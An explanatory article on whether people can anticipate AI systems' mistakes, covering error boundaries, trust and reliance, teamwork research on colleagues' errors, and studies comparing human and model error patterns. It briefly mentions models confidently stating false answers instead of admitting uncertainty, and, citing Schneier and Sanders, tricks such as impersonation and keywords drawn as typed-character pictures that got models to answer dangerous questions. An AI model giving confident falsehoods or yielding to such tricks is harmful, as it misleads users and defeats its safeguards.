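# Can people learn to anticipate AI systems' mistakes? Error predictability, familiarity and trust

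## What does it mean for an AI's errors to be predictable?

Error predictability is the degree to which a person can tell in advance where an artificial intelligence (AI) system will go wrong. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of tasks the system gets right. Suppose two translation programs are equally accurate overall, but one fails only on legal documents while the other fails on texts of every kind. A travel agency could use the first program freely and a law firm could avoid it, but neither would know which of the second program's pages to check. Research on error predictability comes from psychology, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and machine learning. It is relevant to any work in which a person decides which of a system's outputs to accept.

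*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the subject as a research field, compares six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an expected performance of 62.5%. System A's performance depends almost wholly on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is, so a passenger can estimate either fairly well by checking a map or looking out of the window. Predicting how C and D will perform requires both facts. The failures of E and F follow no simple combination of bends and fog, if they follow a pattern at all. The paper argues that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is better. Passengers need to predict whether the trip will succeed, not each turn of the wheel, and unforeseen output is part of the reason people use systems that write or draw.

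### Four things a person might predict

A person may know how often a system errs, which cases it gets wrong, what form its errors take, and whether any warning comes with them. Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others.

Most published test scores measure only how often a system makes mistakes. An accountant who knows that a program misreads one invoice in fifty can estimate the month's corrections, but doesn't know which invoices to check. If the accountant learns that nearly all the misread invoices are handwritten, checking only the handwritten ones will catch most of the errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an AI agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. AI agents are systems that use tools such as a web browser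 to carry out tasks with many steps.

The form of an error determines which checks will catch it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined 18 current models' wrong answers to questions that most people can answer. In about 40% of cases where a model failed a question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that the question had changed. (Another AI model sorted the errors, so the percentages are rough; a second one put the near misses at 32%.) Skimming for absurd results would miss most of these errors, but recounting or rereading the exact wording would find them. Form also includes severity, which an accuracy score doesn't capture because a formatting slip and a deleted file count the same.

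A system's *error pattern* is where, when and in what form its mistakes occur, as distinct from how many it makes. Its output may also contain *confidence signals*, meaning anything that indicates how likely the output is to be right, from a percentage to a hedge. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for warning of errors through these signals. The everyday sense is broader, because a user may foresee an error of which the output gives no sign.

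### Why a system gets one question right and a similar one wrong

The simplest case is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as patients who are likely to return to hospital within a month and those who are not. Its developers supply many past cases with known outcomes, and a learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes well. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) represent cases as points on a plane with two lines through it. One line divides the cases by their true category and the other by the category the classifier assigns, so the classifier errs on the cases between the lines. Two patients who differ by a few months in age can be close together on this plane, yet the classifier can be wrong about one and right about the other.

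A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far. The program picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This basic loop has no separate step that checks whether the answer is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues mathematically that a model that predicts text well should still produce some false statements, even if its training data contain no factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem persists partly because training and grading reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank.

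Small slips can also build up over a long answer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes the accuracy of transformers, the network design that most language models use, on a class of simple tasks with just two quantities, one of which is a small rate of noise per token. If a process has 500 steps, gets each one right 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from a slip, it finishes correctly only about 61% of the time. Real models can recover from some slips, so this calculation illustrates how errors build up but doesn't predict how often a model will fail.

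Every token depends on the text before it, so changing the wording changes all the probabilities that follow. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that many handled broken tools well but were still sensitive to superficial rewording of the instructions. Kelly and colleagues measured a similar sensitivity on easy questions. They wrote 136 families of four questions, each with one question and three near copies that changed names, order or layout, and put every question to every model six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting a whole family right, with four tries at each question, averaged only 85.8%.

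This result is awkward for users because a model often failed only one question in a family. Among the 12 strongest models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A model that lacked a skill, such as counting partly hidden objects, would be expected to fail all four versions. Failing one version was only a weak sign that the model would fail another. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

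If a model gets a question wrong every time, a user can learn to expect the error, though this may not help them predict how the model will do on a slightly different version of the question. When the answer varies from run to run, the user can learn that the question is risky but can't tell from the question which runs will fail.

### Error boundaries, mental models, trust and reliance

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's *error boundary* as a function *f* that takes a case *x* and the system's answer *h*(*x*), and returns true if the answer is correct and false if it is not. For example, a program that predicts hospital readmissions might err only on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure.

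This differs from the decision boundary, which separates the cases the system answers one way from those it answers another. A loan officer may know for certain that a program will reject every applicant under 21 without knowing which of those rejections are errors, because the officer doesn't know which applicants would have repaid.

A *mental model* is a person's idea of how another person or a system behaves, here mainly of when it makes mistakes. Bansal and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the features of a case the person can see and returns a decision on whether to trust the system. The system may use different features. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed pills, which the electronic record omits, while the program may have test results from an hour ago that the doctor has not read. When two cases look identical to the doctor but differ in the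 program's data, an error with a regular cause will seem random to the doctor. Whether an error is predictable therefore depends partly on who is predicting it and what they can see.

*Trust* is a person's expectation that a system will do a task well when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the output. The distinction goes back at least to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Calibrated trust* is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. The review divides this into "calibration", a match between trust and capability, and "specificity", trust that attaches to particular functions or situations. Someone who expects a 90% accurate assistant to be right 90% of the time on every kind of task has the right overall level of trust but no specificity.

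*Overreliance* means accepting output that one should have checked or rejected. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes the case-by-case definition that researchers now use, which counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. On this view, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system may get good results without relying on it appropriately, because they are merely going along with it. A drawback of this definition is that it counts accepting a wrong answer as overreliance even when nobody had reason to doubt the answer.

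People's reliance on a system often doesn't match their trust in it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also matter. People may also rely on a system they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI even though they named invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust it. They showed high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The paper's explanation is that social factors drove the choice of whom to consult more than judgements of competence did.

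Software developers show a similar split in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. The respondents chose to take part, and developers can use a tool while checking every line it writes, so the figures do not establish overreliance. They do show that wide use is poor evidence of trust. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's advice. Differences in attitude therefore accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour, so measuring only one of the two gives little information about the other.

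### What predictable errors are worth

Knowing an assistant's error boundary can greatly affect how much a user gains from its help. Suppose a user receives an assistant's answer to each of 100 tasks, with the payoffs Bansal and colleagues used in a game-like experiment. Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and doing the task oneself earns nothing.

Suppose an assistant is 90% accurate over 100 tasks, and a user earns 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for doing a task alone. A user who knows which 10 answers are wrong accepts the other 90, does the remaining 10 tasks alone and earns 90 × 4 = 360 cents. A user who can't tell which answers are wrong and accepts them all loses 10 × 16 = 160 cents of that, which leaves 200. If the assistant is 80% accurate, the first user earns 320 cents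 and the second earns 320 − 320 = 0, the same as someone who doesn't use the assistant.

| Accuracy of the assistant | User who knows where the errors lie | User who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 cents | 0 cents |
| 90% | 360 cents | 200 cents |
| 96% | 384 cents | 320 cents |
| 98% | 392 cents | 360 cents |

Two equally accurate assistants can thus differ greatly in value to the person using them, and a less accurate assistant can be the better one to have. The 80% assistant with known errors is worth 320 cents. An assistant whose errors nobody can locate has to reach 96% accuracy to be worth as much. The uninformed user in the example may have a correct idea of the assistant's average accuracy, but that idea lacks specificity. With these payoffs, the user loses a lot of money as a result, because accepting one wrong answer wipes out the gain from four right ones. If accepting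 a wrong answer cost only 1 cent, the user who accepts everything from the 90% assistant would earn 350 cents, and knowing the error boundary would hardly matter.

In the example, people can only accept the answer or do the task themselves, but in practice they can often check an answer for less than it would cost to do the task. Suppose a check always reveals whether the answer is right. Checking every answer from the 90% assistant is then better than accepting every answer as long as each check costs less than 1.6 cents, which is the 160-cent difference spread over 100 tasks.

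Real users also have only partial knowledge of an assistant's errors. A user who spots only five of the ten errors earns 280 cents, as does one whose overcautious rule avoids all ten but who needlessly does 20 other tasks alone. Where errors vary from run to run, there may be no exact boundary between the tasks the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong. If the ten errors fall at random among 20 tasks of a recognisable kind, the best policy is to do all 20 alone, so even a user who understands the assistant perfectly earns 320 cents instead of 360.

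Finally, every wrong answer in the example costs the same. If one of the ten errors deleted a database and cost 500 cents, while the other nine still cost 16 each, a user who accepted everything would end up 284 cents in debt. A user who could foresee only the database error would finish with 216 cents.

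## Why does working together depend on anticipating other people's mistakes?

People who work together plan around one another. A cook who has to serve fish and sauce at the same moment starts the sauce when a colleague puts the fish on. If that colleague tends to forget to heat the pan, the cook learns to look at the pan first. The argument that coordination depends on anticipating mistakes generalises from cases like this:

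1. In joint work, what one person should do depends on what the others will do.
2. People therefore have to predict one another's actions well enough to plan their own.
3. Everyone makes mistakes, so predictions that leave mistakes out will sometimes fail and upset the plan.
4. Nobody has time to check everything that everyone else does.
5. People who work together therefore need some idea of where the others' mistakes will fall, so that they can check or help in the right places.

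### Predicting what colleagues will do

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, traffic and football coaching. In their account, work is joint when people intend to do it together and each person's actions depend on the others', so two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not performing a duet. Joint work requires an agreement to cooperate, usually unspoken, that commits everyone to give warning before dropping out. It also requires *mutual predictability*, the ability to foresee one another's actions well enough to plan one's own. People must be able to redirect one another when conditions change, and they must maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

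These requirements support one another. In an example that Klein and colleagues adapt, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and wants to follow Alice's car. If they have agreed on this, Alice drives more slowly and avoids complicated shortcuts. If Bob has only heard from a go-between that Alice will lead, he may see her turn into side streets, conclude that she is lost and drive off on his own.

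Teams become predictable largely through long experience of working together. Klein and colleagues describe a senior anaesthetist who returned to an operating room and remarked that the patient's heart was beating fast. The resident replied that this was better than slow, which was enough for the anaesthetist to realise that the heart rate had dropped and the treatment had overshot. Organisations with high staff turnover can't wait for this kind of understanding to develop, so they write down procedures instead. New employees can then predict what a colleague will do from the colleague's role, without knowing them personally.

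People also predict their teammates' actions by asking what they themselves would do. Klein and colleagues think this is reasonable in many settings, though less powerful than imagining the situation from the other person's position, but that it usually doesn't work for machines. Their example is a simulator study by Sarter and Woods (2000) with 18 experienced pilots. Each pilot entered altitude limits for the approach to one runway and was then told to land on another. When the pilot entered the new runway, the flight software deleted the limits, although they still applied. A human co-pilot would have kept them in mind. Four pilots never noticed the deletion, and 12 of the 14 who did notice were too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

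The software was working as designed, so the pilots had failed to predict a normal action rather than a malfunction. The display contributed to the problem, because the only sign of the change was that two indications disappeared. But a pilot who expected the deletion would have known to check the display for it.

### From actions to mistakes

According to Klein and colleagues, a relay runner waiting for the baton should watch how tired the incoming teammate looks and how ragged their stride has become, and may set off more slowly to take the baton early. The runner is predicting how the teammate will fall short, as well as when they will arrive, and has to act on that prediction before the shortfall does any damage.

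It is harder to foresee what a colleague doesn't know. Klein and colleagues repeatedly found the same breakdown. One person assumes that another has certain information. The other person lacks it and doesn't know that it matters, so never asks, and the first person takes the silence as confirmation. In one flight simulation, the crew suspected a fuel leak in one wing but thought that the gauge might be faulty. The captain reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and had lost track of the discussion. The captain had not anticipated that a busy pilot might misunderstand the question, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

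Research on teams treats this kind of allowance as a skill. *Is there a “Big Five” in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) reviews about 20 years of work on what makes teams effective and identifies five components, two of which concern colleagues' failings. Mutual performance monitoring means keeping an eye on colleagues' work while doing one's own, to catch slips before or soon after they happen. Backup behaviour means giving a struggling colleague advice, helping with the task or taking it over. The review cites evidence that overloaded people make more errors and that people may not notice their own poor performance, both reasons for someone else to watch. Salas and colleagues also warn that people who don't trust their teammates may see monitoring as spying. They offer these links as propositions for others to test.

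In *When Does Teamwork Translate Into Improved Team Performance?*, Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) tested when watching and helping teammates improves a team's performance. They put 276 business students into 69 teams of four, which defended an area on a screen against enemy vehicles and aircraft. Each player guarded one quarter, and most enemies entered through one player's quarter. In some teams, chosen at random, that player had all four of the team's tanks, its most powerful equipment, and could cope alone. In the others, that player had the same equipment as everyone else and was overloaded. Each team played two 30-minute rounds and lost points for every second an enemy spent in the area. The software counted how often teammates cleared enemies from the busy quarter, and the players filled in a questionnaire about how closely they had watched one another.

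When one player was overloaded, teams that reported more monitoring scored higher in both rounds. Helping went with higher scores only in the first round, perhaps because the overloaded players had improved at their own task by the second. When nobody was overloaded, neither monitoring nor helping went with higher scores. The first-round results were only marginally significant, and teams that had done well may have remembered being more attentive than they were. The experiment also studied overload, a cause of mistakes, and did not ask players to predict particular errors. Even so, it fits the argument that attention to colleagues matters most when a team has a weak point.

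Watching and helping teammates also takes attention away from one's own work. Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues found in *Harmful Help* (2008) that team members who helped others neglected their own work, especially when everyone had about the same amount to do. People who had received a lot of help also did less of their own work in the next task. Porter and co-workers (2003) and Porter (2005) had found that helping improved team performance, but Barnes and colleagues point out that those teams had one member with far more work than the rest. A team that watches and helps everywhere therefore leaves some of its own work unfinished, which gives its members a reason to learn where trouble is likely.

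### Knowing who knows what

To recognise a mistake, a person must know what the colleague was supposed to be doing. Salas and colleagues therefore argue that monitoring and backup both require shared mental models, a common understanding of the task and of each member's part in it. These models matter most under stress, when people talk less and have to rely on what they already expect of one another. They don't have to be identical, and a team whose members all understood the work in exactly the same way would lose the different views that help it adapt.

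Members of a team also learn who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, who first studied this in couples, called it transactive memory. Each person remembers some things and relies on the others for the rest. Someone who knows that a colleague remembers the wiring of a device but not the order of assembly can ask that colleague for help with the wiring and step in during assembly.

Lewis and Herndon (2011) summarise a 1995 experiment in which Liang and colleagues tested the idea. Liang's team taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later everyone assembled a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in groups stayed with the same people, while the others joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Lewis and Herndon report that Liang's team attributed this to transactive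 memory, and that later laboratory and field studies have consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

On its own, the radio experiment can't separate the effect of knowing who knows what from the effect of being used to one another, because the groups that trained together had both advantages. It also didn't measure whether people could predict which step a partner would get wrong. The results support the claim that experience with particular people helps a team, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from anticipating mistakes.

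### Safeguards built around expected mistakes

Much of the anticipation of mistakes at work happens long before the work starts. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that life experience makes it fairly easy to guess when and where people will make mistakes. People tend to make them near the limits of their knowledge, and more often when they are tired or distracted. Over the centuries, institutions have developed safeguards against such mistakes. Schneier and Sanders list the four below but give no figures on how well they work.

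| Safeguard | Mistake that people expect | How the safeguard works |
|---|---|---|
| Writing on the limb before surgery | The surgeon operates on the wrong side | The mark is there when the surgeon is about to cut |
| Counting surgical instruments | The team leaves one inside the patient | A missing instrument shows up in the count |
| Rotating casino dealers | A dealer makes errors after too long at one task | A fresh dealer takes over |
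| Double-entry bookkeeping | A clerk gets one side of an entry wrong | The two sets of totals no longer match |

Each safeguard depends on knowing how people tend to make mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because they know when errors become likely, hospitals mark limbs because they know where confusion arises, and bookkeepers compare totals because they know what form a mistake usually takes. Someone has already worked out the likely mistake, so the people who use the safeguard don't have to predict it each time.

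Safeguards designed around the mistakes people expect can miss other kinds. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk who pays €500 in rent records €500 leaving the cash account and €500 under rent. If the clerk types €50 under rent, the totals differ by €450 and somebody will look for the reason. But if the clerk records the full €500 under repairs, the totals match and the mistake stays in the books. Similarly, counting surgical instruments won't reveal a wrong diagnosis. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI errors are different in kind from human ones, in which case many existing safeguards would miss them.

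### Do people need to know their colleagues?

Drivers can coordinate without knowing one another. Strangers pass within a metre of each other at high speed, knowing nothing of each other's habits. Klein and colleagues point out that drivers rely on rules and signals instead. A driver who breaks the usual rules to rush a passenger to hospital, for example, may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the car's movements are no longer predictable.

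This shows that people can work together without knowing each other personally, but they may still need to anticipate each other's mistakes. A driver who sees trouble ahead may pump the brakes before slowing down, because the driver behind may be slow to react. Drivers can anticipate this mistake from a stranger because they know how people generally drive.

Procedures also fail when they have gaps that their writers did not foresee. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami whose dispatcher, the airline employee in charge of its route, saw thunderstorms ahead. The dispatcher arranged a detour with the captain and the first air traffic control centre, then turned to the roughly 30 other flights on his list. The next control centre rejected the detour and put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers knew about the storms,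 but their information about the weather there was incomplete. Everyone had done a recognisable part of the job, but nobody had asked what the others might not know. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew had to fly through them to land.

Some procedures need very little anticipation. Two clerks can add up the same column separately and compare totals without knowing where either tends to slip. The check works as long as they don't both make the same mistake. This is still an assumption about their errors, but a much weaker one than assuming you know a colleague's habits.

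### When is anticipation worth the trouble?

Anticipating mistakes may also be unnecessary if they are rare or easy to check for. Suppose a bookkeeper enters 1,000 invoices, and checking an invoice always finds and corrects any error in it. A manager who doesn't know where the errors are can either accept all the invoices or check them all. A manager who knows exactly which ones are wrong can check only those. Knowing this saves the difference between the cost of checking only the wrong invoices and the cost of the cheaper of the other two policies.

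| Error rate, cost of an error and cost of a check | Accept all | Check all | Check only the wrong ones | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, €50, €2 | €1,000 | €2,000 | €40 | €960 |
| 0.1%, €50, €2 | €50 | €2,000 | €2 | €48 |
| 2%, €50, €0.05 | €1,000 | €50 | €1 | €49 |
| 0.1%, €50,000, €2 | €50,000 | €2,000 | €2 | €1,998 |

If *p* is the error rate, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of a check, the saving per invoice is min(*pL*, *c*) − *pc*, which is never more than *c*. The objection is therefore right about a lot of ordinary work. People can accept everything where errors are rare and do little damage, and they can check everything where checks cost almost nothing. A low error rate alone doesn't justify accepting everything, as the last row shows. When a single error is ruinous, it makes sense to check every case, as hospitals do when they count instruments after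 an operation.

The calculation assumes that a full check is possible and can be done in time. A relay runner can't inspect the handover and then decide whether to accept it, because if the baton comes late, the team has already lost the time. Air crews and surgical teams are often in the same position, and for them anticipating a mistake can be worth far more than the effort of a check. Quick checks also usually depend on somebody having already worked out what to look for. Counting instruments takes far less time than searching a patient for every conceivable surgical error.

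### Do people understand their colleagues as well as they think?

The argument assumes that people can anticipate one another's mistakes, but *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers asked roughly 400 people recruited online how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a prisoner will reoffend. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among other participants, who first had to explain the process in detail, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03, so most of the gap disappeared. The results were similar for recruiters and radiologists, though people who had tried to explain a recruiter's decisions still felt that they understood them better than an algorithm's (3.74 against 2.94).

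Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection, meaning that people assume other humans think as they do. In one experiment, they told some participants that assessing prisoners was easy for ordinary people and others that it was very difficult. Those told it was easy had a larger illusion of understanding the judge. Their ratings of their own understanding fell by 1.38 points when they had to explain the judge's process, compared with 0.48 points in the other group. The manipulation made no significant difference for the algorithm. In another experiment, participants had a much smaller illusion of understanding a radiologist if they first described how they differed from one.

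These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how well they could predict errors. A nurse who knows that a certain surgeon rushes the last operation of the day may anticipate mistakes then without being able to explain how the surgeon makes decisions. The participants also judged strangers they had no information about, whereas colleagues see one another's results. The findings therefore don't show that colleagues fail to anticipate one another's mistakes, but they do mean that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence that they succeed. That feeling may also lead people to overestimate how much more predictable humans are than machines.

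When people's work is interdependent, uncaught mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can check everything in time, somebody must have anticipated roughly where the mistakes will fall. This may be a colleague or whoever wrote the procedure years earlier. They don't have to foresee every mistake, but their predictions must direct attention better than chance would, which can only be tested against a record of actual mistakes. Knowing a colleague for a long time helps, but people can often manage with rules and a general knowledge of human failings. If a colleague's mistakes didn't resemble other people's, they would have to rely much more on experience of that colleague.

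## How do AI errors differ from human ones, and do they still?

Complaints that AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways predate today's chatbots. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) observed that image classifiers often seemed strange to their users, which he attributed to people expecting AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. Many more people had this experience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within days, Alberto Romero based an argument on it in *The Alienness of AI Is a Bigger Problem Than Its Imperfection*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge.

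Romero acknowledged that people often fail, but argued that language models often make mistakes that no person would make, and that nobody can say beforehand where. He had just taken a minute to recognise a small dog in a photograph. Another viewer might have taken the dog for a goat, but would still have seen an animal, because people share the biases behind their mistakes. ChatGPT failed less often than earlier models, but its failures were just as unlike human ones. Romero thought this could make matters worse, because a chatbot that alternates between excellent and very poor answers is harder to deal with than one that is always poor. He thought people would place undeserved trust in a machine that resembled a person in every way except that it made random mistakes.

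Schneier and Sanders later divided the difference into four parts, which makes it easier to test.

| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes, according to Schneier and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Location | They come at the edge of a person's knowledge | They come anywhere, including on very easy questions |
| Clustering | One calculus mistake makes others likely | They spread fairly evenly over all topics |
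| Timing | They increase with fatigue and distraction | They come at seemingly random times |
| Warning | The person often admits to not knowing | The system sounds just as confident as when it is right |

In their example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. A company that wants business advice from a model therefore has to make sure that it can answer questions about profit correctly and that it won't make errors about something as basic as what money is.

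Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some AI errors resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a model's answer completely, but people's answers to polls also depend on wording. Models tend to guess familiar place names, much as people give whatever answer comes to mind first. Some models miss facts in the middle of long documents. Swindlers also use some of the tricks that make models break their rules, such as pretending to be somebody else. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the key words as pictures made of typed characters.

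The article dates from January 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Each of its four points can now be checked against measurements.

### Do AI systems fail on what people find hard?

The errors of current AI models are not entirely random, so knowledge of a task may help people predict them. Ordinary experience of people is not enough, because the errors don't follow the same pattern as human ones.

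Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 short questions using only pen and paper, and compared their results with those of 18 current models. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76% correct) and best on questions about pictures (84%). The reverse was true of the models, which got 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on the pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

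Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the researchers looked for questions that models fail, and the model figures come from only the 136 questions that remained after later checks. Still, random errors would not produce a reversed order. A person who relied on their own sense of difficulty here would check the sums and accept the counting unchecked.

School mathematics is a fairer test because the questions weren't chosen to make models fail. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, for which the error rates of hundreds of thousands of students are public. It tested models with and without extended reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The students' error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy without extended reasoning, and 18% with it. These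 shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.4, so models tend to do worse on problems that students find hard, but there are many exceptions. Part of the drop may occur because accuracy varies less between problems when models do well. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 99.4% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting.

Park and colleagues also found mistakes that a maths teacher would not expect. Of the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, the model Qwen3-VL-32B usually solved 11 without extended reasoning but usually failed them with it. In some such cases, models replaced the textbook method with a more advanced one. Overall scores don't reveal these patterns. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar accuracy, but extended reasoning helped Sonnet 4 mostly on problems that students found easy and Sonnet 4.5 mostly on problems that they found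 hard.

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found a similar pattern. The small model GEITje 7B Ultra solved 25% of the puzzles that all three human attempts got right and 5% of those that all three got wrong. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts got wrong. A manual review of these puzzles found no single cause.

In some work, the tasks people find hard are not reliably the ones AI gets wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools results on AI marking of short exam answers, found no reliable relation between how closely human markers agreed with one another on a question and how closely the AI agreed with them. Human markers tend to disagree when the question or the marking guide is ambiguous, while the models' failures often came from other things, such as children's spelling. A school therefore could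 not reliably avoid AI marking errors by giving the AI only the questions on which its teachers agree.

The best evidence that AI errors resemble human ones comes from everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with two possible completions, such as whether a glass breaks after someone bumps it off a table. People and models did worse on the same kinds of scene. For example, both were less accurate on directions relative to a nearby painting than on directions relative to a distant city. The model that most resembled people, gemma-4-12b, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across question types.

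But that model answered only 61% of the questions correctly, against 71% for the people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right and resembled people less. The Korean and Dutch results also suggest that difficulty for people predicts errors best in models that are about as good as people or worse. Stronger models solve much of what people find hard. They make fewer errors as a result, but the remaining ones are odder and no more likely to occur where people would expect them.

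### Measuring how many errors two parties share

These comparisons mostly concern kinds of question. A stricter test is whether people and models fail on the same individual cases. *Error consistency* measures how far two parties err on the same cases, beyond what their error rates alone would produce. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) credits Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with bringing the measure into comparisons of people and machines. It uses a statistic called kappa:

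κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two parties agree on a case when both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 cases right, and they share 5 of their 10 errors. Both are then right on 85 cases and wrong on 5, so observed agreement is (85 + 5)/100 = 0.90. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

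| Errors shared, out of 10 each | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Most measurements so far concern vision. In *LAION-C* (2025), which used images unlike those that models normally train on, kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. These values are hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with one another, which *HumanVQA* (2026) measured for questions about pictures. The best of its 20 models had a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus. A single participant's kappa with the other participants was 0.63 or 0.51, depending on the viewing conditions, but only 0.37 or 0.39 when people saw the picture briefly.

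Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with ten people who had named objects from their silhouettes. The overlap in errors between two people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, four reached that level, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 had a median kappa of about 0.38, or 78% of the human value. Some of those 30 were just as accurate as the four leaders and came from the same class of commercial model. A model's errors can therefore overlap with people's about as much as another person's do, but you can't tell from its accuracy whether they do.

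The kappa values for humans also weaken Romero's claim that everyone shares the same biases. In the example above, a kappa of 0.44 means sharing half of one's errors. Two people looking at silhouettes share only slightly more than that, so even people make many mistakes that their colleagues wouldn't.

Kappa can also make a very accurate model's errors look less like human errors than they are. Suppose a model is right on 99 of 100 cases and a person on 90, and the model's only error is one that the person also makes. Observed agreement is 0.91 and expected agreement is 0.892, so kappa is just 0.17, the highest value possible at those accuracies. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's kappa with people necessarily approaches zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision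 variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy were at least part of the reason for the low values in early comparisons of people and networks. When a model rarely fails, a low kappa is therefore weak evidence that its errors differ from people's, and examining the errors themselves is more informative.

### Do AI errors cluster?

Current models' errors are not spread evenly over topics, contrary to Schneier and Sanders's claim. About 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected came from misperceiving a picture, although only 58% of the questions had one. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question.

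The claim is closer to the truth within Kelly and colleagues' families of near-identical questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would do this for all four questions 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time. The actual figure was 80.5%, so its failures clustered within families only slightly.

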